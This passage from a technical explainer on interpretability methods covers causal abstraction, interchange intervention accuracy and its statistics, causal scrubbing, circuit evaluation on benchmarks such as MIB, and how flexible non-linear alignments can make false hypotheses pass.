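accuracy on the other group ≈ 0.989 − 0.34 × EMD in training

EMD explained 73% of the variation in accuracy, but a reduction of 0.025, like the one in the table, would predict a gain of less than one percentage point. The 30 runs also included three different training losses, so the relationship may partly reflect which loss was used. Grant and colleagues present the method as a first step and warn that a smaller departure doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

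The loss has no target when the intended values never occur together, because there are no natural activations to average. This happens if the hypothesis treats A and B as separate variables and the edit is supposed to produce A = 3 with B = 2, a combination that never occurs naturally. The method can therefore remove accidental side effects of a swap, but it can't produce a natural state when the intended combination has none.

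### Making features more orthogonal

Miller and colleagues reduce a different source of coupling, the overlap between feature directions. They insert an autoencoder trained with their overlap penalty after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and fine-tune the model with it in place. To limit computation, each training step applies the penalty to only 1,024 of the 65,536 features. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between penalty strengths. They report that a stronger penalty made interventions more isolated, based on name swaps like the one that produced Aquaman.

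However, 65,536 directions can't all be at right angles in a stream with 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound, a theorem that Miller and colleagues cite, implies that a feature's squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least 27.4 on average. Even in the best possible dictionary, adding 5 units of a typical feature would therefore change each of the other readings by about 0.1. Spreading the interference evenly still helps, because changes this small may not be enough to activate another feature.

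Orthogonal feature directions don't remove coupling that comes from the computation. In the small network, A and B are separate neurons, so their directions are at right angles. But B always equals 2A, and H still responds when an edit breaks that relation.

### The cost of keeping every relation

The small network shows what a researcher gives up by allowing only natural states. Each edit below starts from the run with x = 1, and the output is Y = A + B + H, where H = ReLU(2A − B − 1).

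| Edit | (A, B) | H | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 3 and freeze B | (3, 2) | 3 | 8 |
| Project that state onto the natural line | (1.4, 2.8) | 0 | 4.2 |
| Set A to 3 and move B with it | (3, 6) | 0 | 9 |
| Keep A and choose B to match | (1, 2) | 0 | 3 |

The last three edits keep H silent, but Y = 3A in all of them, so they can't show how much of the output comes from A and how much from B. If Y = pA + qB, every pair of weights with p + 2q = 3 gives the same outputs on natural states. These pairs include p = q = 1, where the output depends equally on A and B, and p = 3, q = 0, where it depends only on A. The only natural edit that changes A also changes B, and it has the same effect as changing the input.

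A little natural variation is enough to find p and q separately. If B normally differs from 2A by about 0.1, the researcher can hold A fixed and raise B by 0.1. H stays inactive. The output rises by 0.1, so q is 1 and p must also be 1. Such small effects are measurable because the network adds no noise, but the calculation needs enough numerical precision. In bfloat16, the format Nadaf used, neighbouring numbers near 3 are about 0.016 apart, so float32 is a better choice.

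If B is exactly 2A, any experiment that changes one without the corresponding change in the other must leave the natural states. The researcher can at best keep the departure small, check that it activates no silent units, and report the result as the effect of A in a state that no input produces.

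## Testing a whole causal hypothesis

Patching one activation shows that the output depends on it. A claim about a mechanism also specifies which quantities the network computes, where it holds them and how it combines them. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a small causal model, like those used in distributed alignment search, correctly describes a network.

### Matching interventions

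Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. To test this, a researcher needs an alignment, which assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable and gives a rule for translating the group's state into the variable's value. Some neurons may not correspond to any variable in the causal model.

Geiger and colleagues state the requirement as an equation:

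τ(Solve(L with edit I)) = Solve(H with edit ω(I))

Here L is the network, H is the causal model, τ translates states and ω translates edits. Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and then applying it to the causal model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that establishing where the network represents each variable requires, in addition to this equation, the condition that each variable has its own group of neurons.

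The base input (1, 2, 3) gives an output of 6, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives S = 9. If we copy the neurons for S from the source run into the base run, the causal model predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 is consistent with the hypothesis, but this pair of inputs is a poor test. Each of the three numbers is 3 larger in the source, so the prediction is the same whichever two of them the neurons hold. A better test would use a source in which the numbers change by different amounts.

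| What the patched neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 6, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 19 |
| x + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |

Even with better inputs, a correct prediction shows only that these neurons affect the output through x + y, not that the network has already added x and y at this point. One neuron might hold x and another y, with a later layer adding all three numbers. The translation rule would then do the addition, and the test would still succeed.

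In the edited run, S is 9 although x is 1 and y is 2. No input produces this combination in either the network or the causal model, so the test breaks the coupling between S and its inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the mismatch won't affect the output, because nothing after S uses x or y directly. If it does affect the output, a later layer may use x on ordinary inputs, or the mismatch may have activated a hidden pathway. The unit audit from the previous section helps distinguish these cases.

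Geiger and colleagues define the translation only for values that some input produces. They demonstrate it on a hand-built network that computes whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation, equal or unequal. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 combinations of base and source when one variable changes, and 531,441 when both change, each with its own source. Their code confirms exact agreement for every combination. A language model has far too many inputs to test every combination, so researchers have to sample.

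### What 97 correct predictions in 100 support

Suppose the network matches the causal model in 97 of 100 sampled interventions, an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.97. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.92 to 0.99, and it applies only to the kinds of inputs and interventions that the researcher sampled. For instance, if the researcher sampled only numbers below 10, the test doesn't measure whether the network matches the causal model on three-digit numbers.

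Asiaee proposes stating the claim as an average over specified distributions of inputs and interventions. In one common design, each variable in the causal model has a probability p of taking its value from another input. With ten variables, p = 0.1 swaps one on average and p = 0.5 swaps five. Accuracy at p = 0.1 therefore supports a much weaker claim than the same accuracy at p = 0.5.

The usual interval also assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. In practice, people often check the results after 100 or 500 interventions and stop when they look good, which makes the interval too optimistic. Asiaee's remedy is an anytime-valid confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. The simplest version extends this far on either side of the average after n interventions:

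bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) ÷ 2n), where δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

With δ = 0.05, the error probabilities δₙ add up to 5% over all possible stopping points. The formula is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, so the intervals are wide.

| Interval | 97 correct of 100 | 970 correct of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial, size fixed in advance | 0.92–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Hoeffding, size fixed in advance | 0.83–1 | 0.93–1 |
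| Hoeffding, valid at any stopping point | 0.71–1 | 0.88–1 |

A tighter version tests each candidate value of the average with bets that would be fair if that value were correct. A simulated gambler bets against the value using only past results, and the method rejects the value if the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the starting stake. In Asiaee's experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions.

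Researchers also like to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, which biases a plain average of the results. Suppose a hypothesis fails only on one type of intervention, which makes up 10% of the target distribution but 55% of the tests. A plain average would put the failure rate at 55%. Asiaee weights each result by its target probability divided by its sampling probability, which is 0.1 ÷ 0.55 for the failing type, and this brings the estimate back to 10%. Drawing a fixed share of tests from the target distribution keeps these weights from becoming too large.

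Asiaee applied the method to image classifiers and to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. It confirmed some claims of high fidelity, but some apparent differences between methods were not statistically supported.

In patching experiments, the method clips each recovery score to between 0 and 1, which can distort the average. If a head scores 0.3 on half of the prompts and −0.3 on the other half, its true average is 0, but the clipped scores average 0.15. The bounds also cover only sampling error, so if a hidden pathway produces the predicted output, the method still counts the result as a success.

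### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions change a variable and check whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead varies everything that the hypothesis allows to vary and checks whether performance survives. For the sum, let neurons A hold S and neurons Z hold z, and suppose that everything else is irrelevant. The procedure, following the algorithm that Geiger and colleagues give, is:

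1. Take a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), for which the causal model outputs 6.
2. Randomly choose another input with the same output, such as (4, 1, 1). Here S is 5 and z is 1.
3. For A, randomly choose an input with S = 5, such as (2, 3, 8), and record A.
4. For Z, randomly choose an input with z = 1, such as (7, 7, 1), and record Z.
5. Give every other component that feeds the output a value from unrelated random inputs.
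6. Compute the output from these values and compare it with the correct answer, 6.

In a deeper network, the procedure repeats these choices at each layer until it reaches the inputs. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains, measured over many base inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, A contributes 5, Z contributes 1, and the output is still 6. If A instead held only x and Z held y + z, the network would still add correctly on ordinary inputs, but the scrubbed run would give 2 + 8 = 10.

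Scrubbing deliberately breaks the coupling between A and Z by taking their values from different inputs. It also separates both from the rest of the network, and A from the particular x and y that produced it. But it preserves any relation between S and z in the data. If every input had z = x + y, a network that ignored Z and output 2A would pass. An interchange intervention that raised S from 3 to 9 and left z at 3 would expose the error, because the prediction is 12 and the network would output 18. Geiger and colleagues note that scrubbing uses the causal model only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it.

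A failed scrub doesn't always refute the hypothesis. In the earlier network, A = x, B = 2A and Y = A + B + H, where H = ReLU(2A − B − 1) is 0 on every natural input, so the hypothesis that H is irrelevant is correct for those inputs. However, Geiger and colleagues' version recomputes an irrelevant component using a separate random draw of x for each of its inputs. If x is equally likely to be 1 or 3, H receives A = 3 and B = 2 in a quarter of the draws. H is then 3, and the output is wrong by 3. Taking H's value from a single ordinary run would avoid this error.

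Passing the test shows that the scrambled details weren't needed for the measured performance, but vague hypotheses pass more easily. At the extreme, a hypothesis in which every detail of the input matters always passes because it leaves nothing to scramble.

### Judging a circuit

A circuit is a less specific hypothesis, because it doesn't have to state what each component computes. Wang and colleagues evaluated their IOI circuit by three criteria. Let F be a performance score, M the model and C the circuit. Anything removed is set to a replacement value.

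- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** for every set K of components in the circuit, removing K from C and from M leaves similar scores.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v after K changes the circuit's score substantially.

Suppose a model scores 1 if either A or B is active, and a component D does nothing.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
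|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No: without A, the circuit scores 0 and the model 1 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes: once A is gone, B is needed |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No: D never matters |

Testing for completeness therefore detects backups missing from the circuit. But a circuit of 26 heads, like the one for IOI, has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The circuit track defines faithfulness as

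f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If these scores are 0 for the ablated model, 3 for the full model and 3.6 for the circuit, f is 1.2. This can happen when the circuit leaves out heads that suppress the answer.

Whether an f of 1.2 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. The benchmark's circuit performance ratio rewards high f, while its circuit–model distance penalises any difference from 1. Both metrics average over circuits of different sizes, which takes minimality into account without an arbitrary cut-off. However, they average over the share of connections kept, so circuits with at most 10% of the connections determine only a tenth of the score, and a method could do well overall without finding good small circuits.

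The best circuit-finding methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or trained a mask that switches connections on and off. The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right connections in addition to how well it scores.

### One mechanism, many circuits

The circuits in ordinary language models aren't known in advance, and repeated searches often find different ones. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences reflect different computations. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by following "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections with little measured effect,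 three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits that worked equally well.

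In the example with A and B, a search that removes unnecessary connections can keep either one, and a small change in the inputs may determine which. The two resulting circuits have nothing in common, although the model computes the same thing each time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests found the difference in all six. The negative result on sequence copying doesn't rule out advantages smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. It also doesn't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

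The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Suppose a head has ten outgoing connections and the circuit includes one. Some evaluations keep all ten because the head belongs to the circuit. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connection. Such a score supports a claim about the heads but not about the connections.

The result also depends on the extraction method. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that ACDC is sensitive to its threshold and metric and that gradient scores vary widely between inputs. They also cite a 2026 study in which IOI circuits found for individual prompts fell into families, so some variation may reflect real differences between prompts. Researchers can help separate real variation from noise by repeating the search, keeping the connections that most runs share, and testing each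 circuit on every condition.

### When the alignment does the computation

The strongest objection to causal abstraction is that a flexible alignment can make a false hypothesis pass. For example, a network might have two hidden units, D1 = x + y and D2 = x + y + z, each computed directly from the inputs. The output is D2, and D1 has no effect on it, so the network doesn't produce its output by first computing x + y and then adding z.

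We now define S as D1 and Z as D2 − D1. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and Z is 3. Setting S to 9 while keeping Z at 3 requires D1 = 9 and D2 = 12, so the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The prediction holds for every pair of inputs. The edit uses information from D1 to change D2, which the network never does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a similar example with logic gates and prove that any reversible translation of this kind preserves the causal relations exactly, so one can call the result an equally valid description of the network. They connect the problem to an old debate about when a physical system implements a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping from physical states to computational states, and "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that such mappings are too easy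 to find.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version for neural networks. If the alignment can be any reversible function within each layer, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
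- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends on the hidden state identifying the input, which lets the alignment compute every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the variables usually form a combination that no input produces, and the alignment can map that combination to any hidden state that leads to the required output. Ordinary inputs don't constrain those states, so the freedom to fit a false hypothesis comes largely from breaking the couplings between variables.

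The theorem proves that such an alignment exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments of increasing complexity. On the task of comparing two pairs for equality, the orthogonal maps of distributed alignment search worked much worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. Using reversible neural networks as the maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even when the small network had random weights.

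The experiments on indirect object identification (IOI) used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's only inner variable was the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. These models can't do the task, so this result falls outside the theorem, which assumes that the network can. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training.

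Alignment failed for a hypothesis in which the small network copies its first input, with accuracy staying near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map with too little capacity. Failure with a flexible map is therefore also inconclusive.

### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

One reply is to allow only rotations. In the network with D1 and D2, no swap along a single rotated direction gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs. On IOI, the accuracy of linear maps also followed the model's own performance more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not formally justify preferring linear maps. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

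Rotations also miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Relaxing the restriction even slightly brings back the problem, because the map in the D1 and D2 example is linear, though not a rotation. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that such maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like a hypothesised variable. In one case, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory, and treat each choice of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

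Another reply is to require the alignment to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained their non-linear map for IOI on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. It had probably learned which hidden states produced particular names. The map did generalise to new examples with names it had seen in training, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue for judging computational explanations by how well they generalise and predict.

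The causal-variable track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark partly enforces this. Its private IOI test set uses names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test set. Distributed alignment search performed best overall, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. Alignment search has an advantage here because it trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores, whereas autoencoder training uses no information about the causal variable. The result shows that autoencoder features are a poor starting point for locating these variables, but they may still be useful for finding unexpected ones.

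The D1 and D2 alignment works for all numbers, so generalisation still doesn't rule it out. Applying the two parts of its edit separately exposes it. Changing D1 to 9 alone leaves the output at 6, while changing D2 to 12 alone produces the whole effect. Another useful control is to train the same type of map on random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did for a single layer.
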